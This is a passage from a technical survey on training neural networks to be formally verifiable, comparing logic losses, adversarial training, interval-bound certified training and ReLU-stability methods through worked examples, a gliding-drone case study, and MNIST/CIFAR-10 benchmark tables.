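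The gliding drone allows a direct comparison of logic losses with adversarial training on a global property. It steers by shifting its centre of mass. Kessler and colleagues trained a network to imitate a conventional controller that guides the drone down the line y = −x, where x is the horizontal position and y the height in metres. The training data came from nine simulated flights with 24 control decisions each.

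The network takes six inputs (two velocities, the pitch angle, the rate at which it changes, x and y) and outputs a position for the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Property 1 says that if the drone is at least a distance t above the line, it should pitch down:

$$y\ge -x+t\;\Rightarrow\;f\ge 0.187$$

Property 2 requires that if the drone is at least t below the line, the output is at most 0.187, which makes the drone pitch up. A proof with a smaller t covers more positions, so it is stronger. When Kessler and colleagues trained networks with a logic loss, they used t = 2. They looked for the smallest t for which Marabou could prove the property.

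| Smallest provable t (metres) | Baseline | Adversarial training | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Property 2 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Every network was far from the 2-metre target. Kessler and colleagues call the provable region "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

Some of the proofs appear vacuous. The companion paper by Flinkow and colleagues gives ranges of 0.48 to 41.71 for x and −41.68 to 4.20 for y, so x + y lies between −41.20 and 45.91. Property 1 with t = 46 applies only where x + y is at least 46, and property 2 with t = 42 applies only where it is at most −42. If both papers used these ranges, no permitted input meets either condition, so any network would pass. In that case, the baseline had no meaningful proof of property 1, and none of the networks had one of property 2.

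On the same assumption, the proofs at 30 and 27 metres cover about 12% and 17% of the area above the line. But even for the 27-metre proof to apply, the drone would have to be at least 22.8 metres along its path and no more than 14.7 metres below the zero height, where the target line would put it at least 22.8 metres below. A controller that follows the line reasonably well would rarely reach such a position.

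DL2 did no better than adversarial training, even though the adversarial network was trained for Lipschitz robustness rather than property 1. Gödel's logic gained another 3 metres, which is too little to rank the methods when the variation between training runs is not reported. Kessler and colleagues also mention differences in network structure and unresolved problems with Marabou, which make the comparison less certain.

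### Why 98% under attack says little here

The companion paper reports much better results, but they come from testing with an attack rather than a verifier. The table gives the percentage of cases that withstood the attack, with the root-mean-square prediction error in brackets, in thousandths of the output's units. Ranges span the results for four fuzzy logics.

| Property | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
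|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.4 (0.36) | 98.4 (0.66) | 98.4 (0.69) |
| Close to the line, suitable pitch: intermediate output | 0.0 (0.36) | 95.3 (1.04) | 82.8 to 85.9 (1.08 to 1.12) |
| Just above the line, diving fast: pitch up | 0.0 (0.36) | 95.3 (1.23) | 92.2 (1.16) |
| Lipschitz robustness near the line | 0.0 (0.36) | 71.9 (1.85) | 93.8 (2.17) |

The outputs span only 0.012, so the errors are larger than they look. They rise from 3% of that range for the baseline to between 5.5% and 18% with a logic loss. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test cases. If so, 98.4% means the attack succeeded in one case.

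If the property were truly global, all 64 searches would cover the same region, so 98.4% would mean the property is false and most searches missed the violation. The result is therefore compatible with a failed proof at 2 metres.

The two drone papers, however, measure slightly different things. The companion paper's networks have hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, while Kessler and colleagues describe layers of 6, 4 and 1. The regions also differ. The condition y ≥ −x + t relates two inputs, so its region has a sloping edge. Marabou can handle the sloping edge, but the training method needs a box-shaped region. Flinkow and colleagues therefore use the horizontal position x₀ of each data point and require y ≥ 2 − x₀.

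As printed, this condition doesn't limit the x that the attack may choose. For a data point at x₀ = 40, the box includes the position x = 10 and y = −35, which is 25 metres below the line. Training would then teach the drone to pitch down where it should pitch up. If the program keeps x equal to x₀, this problem disappears, but the claim that one search covers a global region no longer holds.

The two papers also disagree on the fast-dive property. The companion's baseline satisfied it at none of the randomly drawn inputs, yet Kessler and colleagues report proving a similar property for every network, including the baseline, at every threshold. The papers used different networks and may also have used different conditions. The companion defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, although its range for that input starts at 0.97. Kessler and colleagues apply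 the limit to the other velocity, where it makes sense.

### From the controller to the flight

A proof about the controller alone would not show whether the drone stays near its path, because that also depends on the aerodynamics. Kessler and colleagues examined the complete system with CORA, a tool that computes a region containing every position the drone can reach. After 20 simulated seconds, this region lay within 2 metres of the target line for the adversarially trained controller but not for the baseline.

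This is a more useful guarantee than the 30-metre threshold, but it holds for a narrow set of flights. Only the starting height varied, between 1.43 and 4.29 metres, while the other five starting values were fixed. Allowing more of them to vary made the computed region grow uncontrollably. The controllers may also have differed in how well they flew, and the comparison left out the networks trained with DL2 or Gödel's logic.

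## Training on bounds that cover the whole region

Certified training is the main alternative to a logic loss for anyone who wants a proof. It lowers a computed upper bound on the loss over the whole region, whereas PGD searches the region for the worst input. ART did this for ACAS Xu and tightened its bounds by splitting the region. Splitting is infeasible for images, so an image classifier has to learn weights for which a single pass over the whole region gives a good enough bound.

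### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), the layer-by-layer range calculation from the earlier toy example. The version that later work builds on comes from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). For a layer y = Wx + b, a positive weight takes the lower end of the input range to the lower end of the output range, and a negative weight swaps the ends. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes this as separating the positive and negative parts of W:

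$$\underline{y}=W^{+}\underline{x}+W^{-}\overline{x}+b,\qquad \overline{y}=W^{+}\overline{x}+W^{-}\underline{x}+b$$

A ReLU simply applies to both ends of its input range.

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂; two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂); and two scores, A = 2h₁ − h₂ and B = h₁ + h₂. The data point (0.5, 0.4) has label A, and the radius is 0.15.

| Quantity | At the data point | Range over the box |
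|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| A | 1.7 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| A − B, from the ranges of A and B | 0.7 | −0.8 to 1.8 |
| A − B, written as h₁ − 2h₂ | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

The last row is tighter because it merges the final layer with the property before computing the range. Its lower bound on the margin is still −0.2, so IBP can't prove that A wins. The property is true, though, since the smallest margin in the box is 0.1, at the corner (0.65, 0.25). The IBP bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.35, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.65.

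The training loss is the cross-entropy at the worst-case margin m. With two classes it is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.798 here, compared with 0.403 at the data point. A loss below log 2, about 0.693, means that m is positive, which proves the property. Training can bring the loss below this threshold by changing the weights. For example, if it changes the weight of h₂ in the margin from −2 to −1.4, the lower bound becomes 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04, and IBP alone proves that A wins.

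In a deep network with random weights, the ranges are far too wide to be useful, so training starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. It can also start with the ordinary loss and put more weight on the bound loss as the radius grows.

### Linear bounds for the final step

CROWN-IBP keeps the interval calculation for the hidden layers but bounds the final margin more carefully. It bounds each unstable ReLU above and below with straight lines, then works backward from the margin to the inputs to account for inputs that affect several hidden units.

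In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The input to h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, and the line (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) lies on or above the ReLU throughout that range. The margin subtracts h₂, so an upper line for h₂ gives a lower bound on the margin:

$$h_1-2h_2\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac{4}{3}(x_1-x_2+0.2)\;=\;-\tfrac13x_1+\tfrac73x_2-\tfrac{4}{15}$$

Over the box, the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.25, where it equals 0.1. This is also the true minimum, and it proves the property without any change to the weights. In larger networks, a gap usually remains between the bound and the true minimum.

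Researchers have mostly found that tighter bounds train worse networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) attribute this to earlier findings that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. With careful tuning, however, the tighter CROWN-IBP clearly beats IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, though not at 8/255.

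### What intervals do to the network

Near the data point in the example, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁, so changing each input by up to 0.15 can move it by at most 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. But x₁ raises the margin through h₁ with weight 1 and lowers it through h₂ with weight 2. IBP adds the sizes of these effects instead of letting them partly cancel, so it allows for a movement of 6 × 0.15 = 0.9.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) calls the ratio of the two, 0.67 here, propagation tightness. It reaches 1 only if no input has opposing effects through different hidden units. Training on interval bounds pushes a network toward weights that meet this condition, which rules out many functions it could otherwise learn. Researchers call this over-regularisation.

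Mao and colleagues measured the ratio in networks from several certified training methods. At small radii, the networks with the lowest ratios had the most proofs, and the best ones had ratios close to zero. At large radii, all the networks had much higher ratios, and the ratio had no clear relation to the number of proofs. Reducing the pressure from the bounds therefore helps at small radii but is risky at large ones.

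### Mixing attacks and bounds

Most recent methods reduce that pressure by combining an attack with a bound. SABR first runs PGD to find a bad input, then computes interval bounds only over a small box near it. MTL-IBP computes both losses over the full region and takes a weighted average:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}$$

TAPS passes intervals through the first part of the network and uses an attack on the rest. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same over SABR's small box.

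The methods give the following losses for the example network. SABR's box has a third of the full radius and sits in the corner that PGD finds.

| Loss | Worst margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Attack (PGD) | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.2 | 0.660 |
| SABR | 0 | 0.693 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.798 |

A low mixed loss no longer proves that the network satisfies the property, because only part of the loss covers the whole box. Training on that part makes the network easier to verify, but the developer still has to run a verifier afterward, as with a logic loss.

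In two methods from 2026, a new network learns from a teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the new network to reproduce the output of the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, 2026) trains it to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, even on attacked images, and adds an IBP loss.

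The bound's share can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

### Bounding a logic loss

IBP can bound a logic loss in the same way. Each comparison in a property, such as "this other class scores no higher than the true class", depends on a difference between two scores, which IBP can bound over the box. In most differentiable logics, "and" and "or" are monotone, meaning that making one part worse never improves the whole. Putting the worst-case bound for each part into the logic's formulas therefore gives an upper bound on the loss over the box.

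For example, suppose the bounds show that one rival class scores at least 0.1 below the true class and another scores at most 0.2 above it. DL2's bounded loss is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, and QLL's with p = 5 is 0.240. If training changes the second bound so that this rival scores at least 0.2 below the true class, the losses become 0 and −0.005. Either value proves that the true class scores highest everywhere in the box.

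IBP training is a special case of training on a bounded logic loss. For classification robustness, QLL at p = 1 is the cross-entropy, so its bounded version is the IBP loss. Bounded logic losses extend IBP training to other formulas.

Bounds would also remove DL2's main weakness, which is that its loss is flat at inputs that satisfy the property. A bounded DL2 loss of zero proves the property for that whole box, so training can safely stop there.

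The choice of logic still matters for two reasons. First, STL's "and" isn't monotone, as the earlier example with two rivals showed, so combining the worst value of each part can give a "bound" below the real loss. Its sign would still be right, because STL's "and" is positive only if every part is.

Second, a satisfied bound proves the property only if the logic is sound. Capucci and colleagues call a logic sound if a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification. DL2 is sound at a loss of zero. QLL is sound for "and", but its soft "or" can count as satisfied when both alternatives narrowly fail. Łukasiewicz's "or" has a similar problem because it adds truth values, so two false alternatives with truth 0.5 each add up to 1, or completely true. A developer who wants the bound itself to be a proof could use the plain minimum for "or", as ART did.

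The fuzzy comparison from the 2024 experiments causes a smaller difficulty because it divides by the size of the two scores. A program must therefore compute a separate range for each score and can't use the tighter range for their difference. In the small network, this loosens the bound from −0.2 to −0.8.

### Where the bound loosens

"And" doesn't make a proof any harder, because "A and B" holds throughout the box exactly when A does and B does. "Or" can make it harder, because DL2's bounded loss is zero only if one alternative holds throughout the box. For example, let x range from −1 to 1, and let the property be "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0". The property is true for every x, so the loss is zero at every input. But each alternative fails by up to 1 somewhere in the box, so the bounded loss is 1 × 1 = 1. Splitting the box at zero solves the problem, because one alternative then holds throughout each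 part.

For ACAS Xu's property 2, a single turn would have to outscore "clear of conflict" over the entire box, although the property allows different turns to do so in different places. ART avoids this by splitting the region. The "not both" constraint on the dice photographs also contains an "or", but it may cause little trouble. If a photograph shows the 1, a good network keeps the score for the 6 low throughout the box, so one alternative is enough.

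The bound for an implication uses opposite ends of the premise's and conclusion's ranges, because the worst case combines a true premise with a false conclusion. This ignores any connection between the premise and the conclusion. For example, if the value a of A ranges from −1 to 1, QLL gives "A implies A" a value of a − a = 0 at every input, but the bound is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The quality of the bound varies more when a property compares two runs of a network. For standard robustness, f(x₀) is a fixed list of numbers, so the program only has to check which end of each output's range is further from the corresponding number. If both inputs can vary, the bound is much looser. In the small network, the margin's range is 1.4 wide, so IBP allows two runs to differ by 1.4 even when they receive the same input.

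Plain intervals can prove Lipschitz robustness only for a network whose output is constant over the box. The permitted change, L·‖x − x₀‖, is zero at x₀. IBP compares that minimum with the largest output change anywhere in the box, so the condition appears to fail for any other network. A proof would need bounds on how fast the output changes.

### Work beyond pixel robustness

The 2018 IBP paper stated its method for any linear condition on the outputs, but its experiments tested robustness to pixel changes. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) applies IBP training to changes in an image's content. This changes the input region, but the required output is still the correct label.

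ART is the clearest example of a bounded loss for properties with "and" and "or". De Palma's CC-Dist instead bounds the distance between the new network's features and the teacher's. If a feature ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 over the box and the teacher's value is 0.5, the worst squared difference is 0.4² = 0.16. Adding these worst cases over all features gives an upper bound on the total. The bound may be loose, since different features can reach their worst values at different inputs. De Palma uses it to improve training and doesn't try to prove that the distance stays small.

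Nobody appears to have published work in which they trained a network on interval bounds passed through DL2, QLL or another standard logic and then verified the network. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues wrote that loss-based methods give "(almost) no formal guarantees" and suggested adding ideas from certified training to their framework, but their 2026 experiments still used PGD.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

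Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same code, seven-layer convolutional network and verifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. The figures for CC-Dist and AD-CERT come from Melis and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | about 0 (99.47) | about 0 (99.43) | about 0 (88.67) | about 0 (78.71) |
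| IBP | 98.26 (98.87) | 93.80 (98.54) | 55.99 (67.49) | 35.28 (48.51) |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21 (98.94) | 93.90 (98.48) | 57.11 (67.60) | 32.59 (48.25) |
| SABR | 98.40 (99.08) | 93.68 (98.66) | 63.61 (77.86) | 35.34 (52.71) |
| TAPS | 98.52 (99.16) | 93.95 (98.56) | 61.27 (74.44) | 35.25 (49.96) |
| STAPS | 98.47 (99.11) | 93.64 (98.74) | 64.21 (77.05) | 35.11 (51.49) |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 (99.18) | 93.90 (98.74) | 64.41 (78.82) | 35.41 (54.28) |
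| CC-Dist | – | – | 64.60 (81.55) | 35.52 (55.13) |
| AD-CERT | 98.53 (99.25) | 93.98 (98.85) | 65.08 (79.21) | 35.84 (53.69) |

The newer methods raise certified accuracy by about nine points over IBP at the small CIFAR-10 radius but add very little elsewhere.

Tuning matters about as much as the choice of method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used the same automated search to tune four methods, with 300 trials per benchmark. They compare two settings of each method with earlier work, and the next table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

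| Method, retuned | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 94.00 (98.52) | 55.99 (69.18) | 35.35 (50.98) |
| CROWN-IBP | 93.25 (97.94) | 60.94 (76.33) | 34.41 (52.47) |
| SABR | 93.55 (98.75) | 64.44 (80.15) | 34.96 (54.93) |
| MTL-IBP | 93.73 (98.66) | 64.54 (79.87) | 35.27 (54.18) |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, retuned IBP reaches 94.00% and AD-CERT reaches 93.98%, so eight years of new methods have brought no measurable gain there. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a percentage point as noise, and conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. SortNet is one exception in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. It reaches 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLUs.

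All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they chose settings on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is also uncertain. With the same teacher and code, Melis and colleagues measured 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But De Palma reports 64.60% for CC-Dist, which suggests that Melis and colleagues' version of CC-Dist underperformed.

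Certified training nearly eliminates the gap between the share of images that survive attacks and the share proved robust. On MNIST at 0.1, IBP networks withstood attacks on 98.27% of the images and were proved robust on 98.26%. Among certified methods, the benchmark's largest gap on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is 3.3 points, for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The gap for QLL on MNIST classification robustness was about 22 points.

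### Comparing these figures with logic losses

Classification robustness on MNIST is the only property with comparable measurements for both kinds of training. For this property, verified satisfaction and certified accuracy are the same thing, but almost everything else differs.

| | QLL, 2026 experiments | Certified methods, CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Proved at radius 0.1 | 88.2% | 98.2% to 98.5% |
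| Proved at a larger radius | 46.0% at 0.2 | 93.6% to 94.0% at 0.3 |
| Network | tiny, so that Marabou could finish | seven-layer convolutional network |
| Verifier and time limit | Marabou, 30 seconds | MN-BaB, 1,000 seconds |
| Settings | the same for every logic | tuned for each method |

In most other logic-loss results, even the property is different. For example, the threshold property in the 2024 experiment by Flinkow and colleagues doesn't require a correct label.

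The longer time limit can't explain the whole difference. An attack found counterexamples for about a third of the images on the QLL networks at radius 0.2, so no verifier could have proved more than about 68% of them robust. Network size and training length probably matter a lot. In CTBench, the larger network withstood attacks for 93.83% of the images at radius 0.3 after ordinary adversarial training, without any bounds.

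Yet the verifier proved almost nothing about that network. This is the most useful comparison available because, for this property, QLL at p = 1 adds ordinary adversarial training to the prediction loss. With the same architecture and verifier, IBP and adversarial training produced networks that withstood attacks about equally often, but almost all the proofs were for the IBP network. The bounds therefore helped here mainly by making robustness provable.

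The "about 0" is based on a small sample. Mao and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each adversarially trained network, and none finished within 1,000 seconds. Ten failures on one network are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, but a high rate is unlikely because the same thing happened for two attack-based methods in all five settings. The undecided images may still be robust.

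No published study appears to have run logic losses and certified training under one protocol. The clothing and footwear property would suit such a test because its only logical connective is "and". Researchers could train the same small network with QLL at the PGD input, with QLL at interval bounds, and with a mixture of the two, then verify all three with the same tool and time limit.

### The case for each method

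Training on bounds directly optimises the quantity that the proof depends on. A low enough bound is itself a proof, and including even a small share of bound loss in training makes a large network verifiable. The main objection is that bound training over-regularises the network, most seriously at large radii. Computing bounds also requires a rule for every operation in the network and the property, and these rules can be loose for "or", implications and comparisons between runs.

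Logic losses are far more flexible. Daggitt and colleagues note that, with a suitable logic, any well-typed Vehicle specification can become a loss, and that developers can add it to ordinary training or use it for fine-tuning afterward, though this doesn't guarantee the property. QLL's results on clothing and footwear suggest that this trade-off may be acceptable for small networks that a complete verifier can handle. For a network the size of CTBench's, the evidence from adversarial training suggests that a logic loss without bounds would leave most cases undecided.

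The best certified methods already combine an attack with a bound. A logic loss could combine them the same way, without new theory, for properties built from "and" and comparisons of scores.

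## Training networks that are easier to prove

Training can also make a network easier to verify, which can raise the share of inputs for which the property is proved even if it holds for no more of them. This approach mostly aims to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, the units whose input can be either negative or positive within the region, and doesn't target the property itself.

### How unstable units multiply the work

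A complete verifier may have to split the problem in two at each unstable ReLU, so k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers can usually discard most cases early, but each ReLU that becomes stable halves the maximum number of cases.

Interval bounds can show that a unit is stable before any splitting. Suppose four hidden units take the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the data point is (0.5, 0.2). The table gives the range of each unit's input at three radii.

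| Input to the unit | At the data point | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| x₂ − x₁ | −0.3 | −0.34 to −0.26 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | −0.1 | −0.18 to −0.02 | −0.5 to 0.3 | −0.9 to 0.7 |
| 2x₁ − 4x₂ | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.32 | −0.4 to 0.8 | −1.0 to 1.4 |
| Unstable units | | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cases, at most | | 1 | 4 | 8 |

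If each input can change by up to ε, a first-layer unit's input can change by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. A unit whose input is c at the data point is therefore stable exactly when

$$|c|\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

At a fixed radius, training can make a unit stable by shrinking its weights or by moving c away from zero. For example, lowering the third unit's bias by 0.3 would make it inactive throughout the box of radius 0.1.

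Whether a unit is stable depends on the box of inputs around each image. The same unit can be active throughout one image's box and inactive throughout another's, so a network can have mostly stable units around each image without being close to linear overall.

### The ReLU stability loss

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, turned this idea into a training loss. For a unit whose input has lower bound l and upper bound u, the loss is

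$$L_{\text{RS}}=-\tanh(1+l\,u)$$

The product l·u is negative only when the bounds have opposite signs, which means the unit is unstable. At radius 0.1, the two stable units in the example have losses of −0.90 and −0.78, and the two unstable ones have losses of −0.69 and −0.59. The boundary between stable and unstable units is a loss of −tanh(1), or about −0.76. The loss changes fastest with l·u at l·u = −1 and is almost flat when the product is far below that, so training does little to stabilize very unstable units.

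In deeper layers, interval bounds are so wide that some stable units look unstable. Xiao and colleagues reduced this error by cancelling terms that pass through units known to be always active. For instance, if x lies between 0 and 1, the units x + 2 and 2 − x are both always active. Plain intervals put their sum between 3 and 5, although it is always 4. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable units by 128.5%, while the improved bounds overestimated it by less than 37%.

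The method combines the stability loss with three simpler measures. L1 regularisation adds the sum of the absolute values of all weights to the loss, which drives many weights to zero. Weight pruning then sets any weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. ReLU pruning removes units that are active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and makes units linear if they are inactive on fewer than 10%. Zero weights leave fewer variables in the linear problems that the verifier solves. Smaller weights also make first-layer units more stable, by the inequality above.

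The table shows what happened as they added each measure to adversarial training on MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Proved (%) | Mean solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22.0 |
| + weight pruning | 98.99 | 89.13 | 11.7 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6.4 |
| + stability loss | 98.68 | 94.33 | 0.5 |

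L1 regularisation made the largest difference, even though the verifier had an hour per image in the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image in the others. The stability loss then made solving 13 times faster. With more weight on this loss, the network had 16% as many unstable units as one trained without it, and solving was 65 times faster, but accuracy was one percentage point lower.

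Attack results indicate whether these networks became more robust or only easier to verify.

| Setting | Stability loss | Accuracy (%) | Withstood attack (%) | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No | 97.75 | 91.64 | 77.99 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Yes | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 |
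| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share that withstood the attack didn't change, so the extra proofs probably came from easier verification. On CIFAR-10, the proved share nearly tripled, but accuracy fell by ten points and the share that withstood the attack fell by more than four points. That network was probably less robust than the one trained without the stability loss. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units.

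The MNIST figures were among the best of their time, but certified training has since reached about 94% at radius 0.3.

### Later methods

Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe two other recent approaches in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024). The method in *Training for Verification: Increasing Neuron Stability to Scale DNN Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) changes the biases of unstable units during training, as in the example with the third unit. The method in *VNN: Verification-Friendly Neural Networks with Hard Robustness Guarantees* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) sets weights to zero after training by solving an optimisation problem with integer variables. Liu and colleagues object that this second method is slow and may not work for large networks.

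Their own method uses a PGD search at each training step, rather than computing bounds, to look for an input in the box that changes the pattern of hidden activations as much as possible. The loss then penalises larger angles between the hidden layers' activation vectors at that input and at the original image, as well as differences between the two outputs.

Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radius 0.3 and verified them with α,β-CROWN, allowing two minutes per image. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of stable units, then the percentage of images with a proof. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

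| Network and radius | Adversarial training | TRADES | Stability loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.2 | 65.7 / 86.7 | 34.8 / 89.5 | 25.2 / 79.0 | 64.5 / 92.2 |
| Small, 0.3 | 40.7 / 35.5 | 6.2 / 29.4 | 2.4 / 7.0 | 47.8 / 60.1 |
| Large, 0.2 | 10.0 / 0.2 | 17.2 / 2.3 | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.7 / 46.3 |
| Large, 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 0.0 |

The small network has about 160,000 weights and the large one 1.9 million. The consistency loss gave the most proofs in the first three rows, with accuracy of about 99%. In the last row, the verifier proved nothing, even though more than half the units were stable and about 92% of images withstood an attack. This is probably because the number of cases depends on the number of unstable units rather than their share, and a large network can have many unstable units even when most are stable.

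The comparison with the stability loss looks unfair. A network trained for stability ended up with only 2.4% stable units, far fewer than a network given ordinary adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.68% on a network of similar size at the same radius, with an older verifier and the same time limit. The stability loss did worst at the radius used in training, which counts against Liu and colleagues' argument that it performs worse when the radius changes. Poor tuning or the absence of L1 regularisation and pruning seems a more likely explanation for the low result.

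Adding the consistency loss to the stability loss raised the proved share at radius 0.3 from 7.0% to 79.4% on the small network and from zero to 38.9% on the large one, while accuracy fell by 3.5 and 0.5 points, respectively. But the consistency loss doesn't always help. On another small network with ordinary adversarial training, adding it left the proved share almost unchanged at this radius and lowered the share that withstood an attack by 21.6 points.

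### Whether logic losses make proofs easier

Training with a logic loss might also make networks easier to verify, but the evidence from the 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues seems mixed. On the clothing and footwear property, DL2 raised the share of undecided cases far above the baseline's, while QLL at p = 1 left it almost unchanged.

The next table includes the results at half the radius. Its last column gives the percentage of unrefuted images that stayed undecided.

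| Networks | Radius | Refuted (%) | Undecided (%) | Undecided, of those not refuted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 79.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Baseline | 0.05 | 33.6 | 12.4 | 19 |
| DL2 | 0.1 | 32.4 | 36.6 | 54 |
| DL2 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 0.1 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 58 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 12 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

DL2's undecided share may be high because its networks are harder to refute. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so a network that fails badly leaves few cases undecided. If training removes the easy counterexamples but leaves many images close to failing, the verifier has to search much longer. The baseline shows the same effect with its weights unchanged. Halving the radius made counterexamples rarer, and the undecided share rose from 1.8% to 12.4%, even though a smaller radius cannot make a stable unit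 unstable. A low undecided share is therefore not evidence of stable units.

The baseline at radius 0.05 and DL2 at radius 0.1 have almost the same refuted share, but DL2's undecided share is three times as large, so fewer counterexamples can't be the whole explanation. The larger box can make more units unstable, which may account for the rest.

QLL's low undecided share may come from larger margins. When the true class has a large lead, even loose bounds can prove the property, and the verifier needs few splits. DL2's loss doesn't reward a larger lead once the property holds. QLL's loss has a built-in margin, which at p = 1 is 1.1 with three rival classes and 1.6 with five. At p = 10 it is a tenth of that. The undecided share was 2.0% at p = 1 and between 8% and 12% at higher values of p. This fits the margin explanation, but the shares at higher p have standard deviations of about 10 to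 12 percentage points.

STL complicates this explanation, because its loss also rewards larger margins, yet the verifier leaves a similar share of cases undecided for STL and DL2. A margin's size matters only relative to the error in the bounds, and scaling up every score increases both.

QLL might also produce fewer unstable units. Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect this from adversarial training, and their argument carries over to logic losses. If the lead of one class over another is a linear function, m(x) = w·x + b, its lowest value in the box is

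$$\min_{x\in B_\varepsilon(x_0)} m(x)\;=\;m(x_0)-\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

For a linear network, training on the worst input with a signed loss, such as QLL's, includes L1 regularisation. Training with DL2 includes it only while the worst input violates the property. Real networks aren't linear, but Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training left many of their weights near zero. This effect alone was too weak to make verification practical.

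Fewer easy counterexamples probably explain much of DL2's high undecided share, and larger margins are the most plausible reason for QLL's low share. But QLL's share isn't always low. On MNIST classification robustness, it was 30.0%, compared with zero for the baseline, where Marabou refuted every case.

### A test to separate the explanations

Flinkow and colleagues don't report how many ReLUs were unstable. Counting them would require computing interval bounds once per image. Most of the ReLUs in these small networks probably follow the first convolution, where the intervals are exact, so the count would be fairly accurate.

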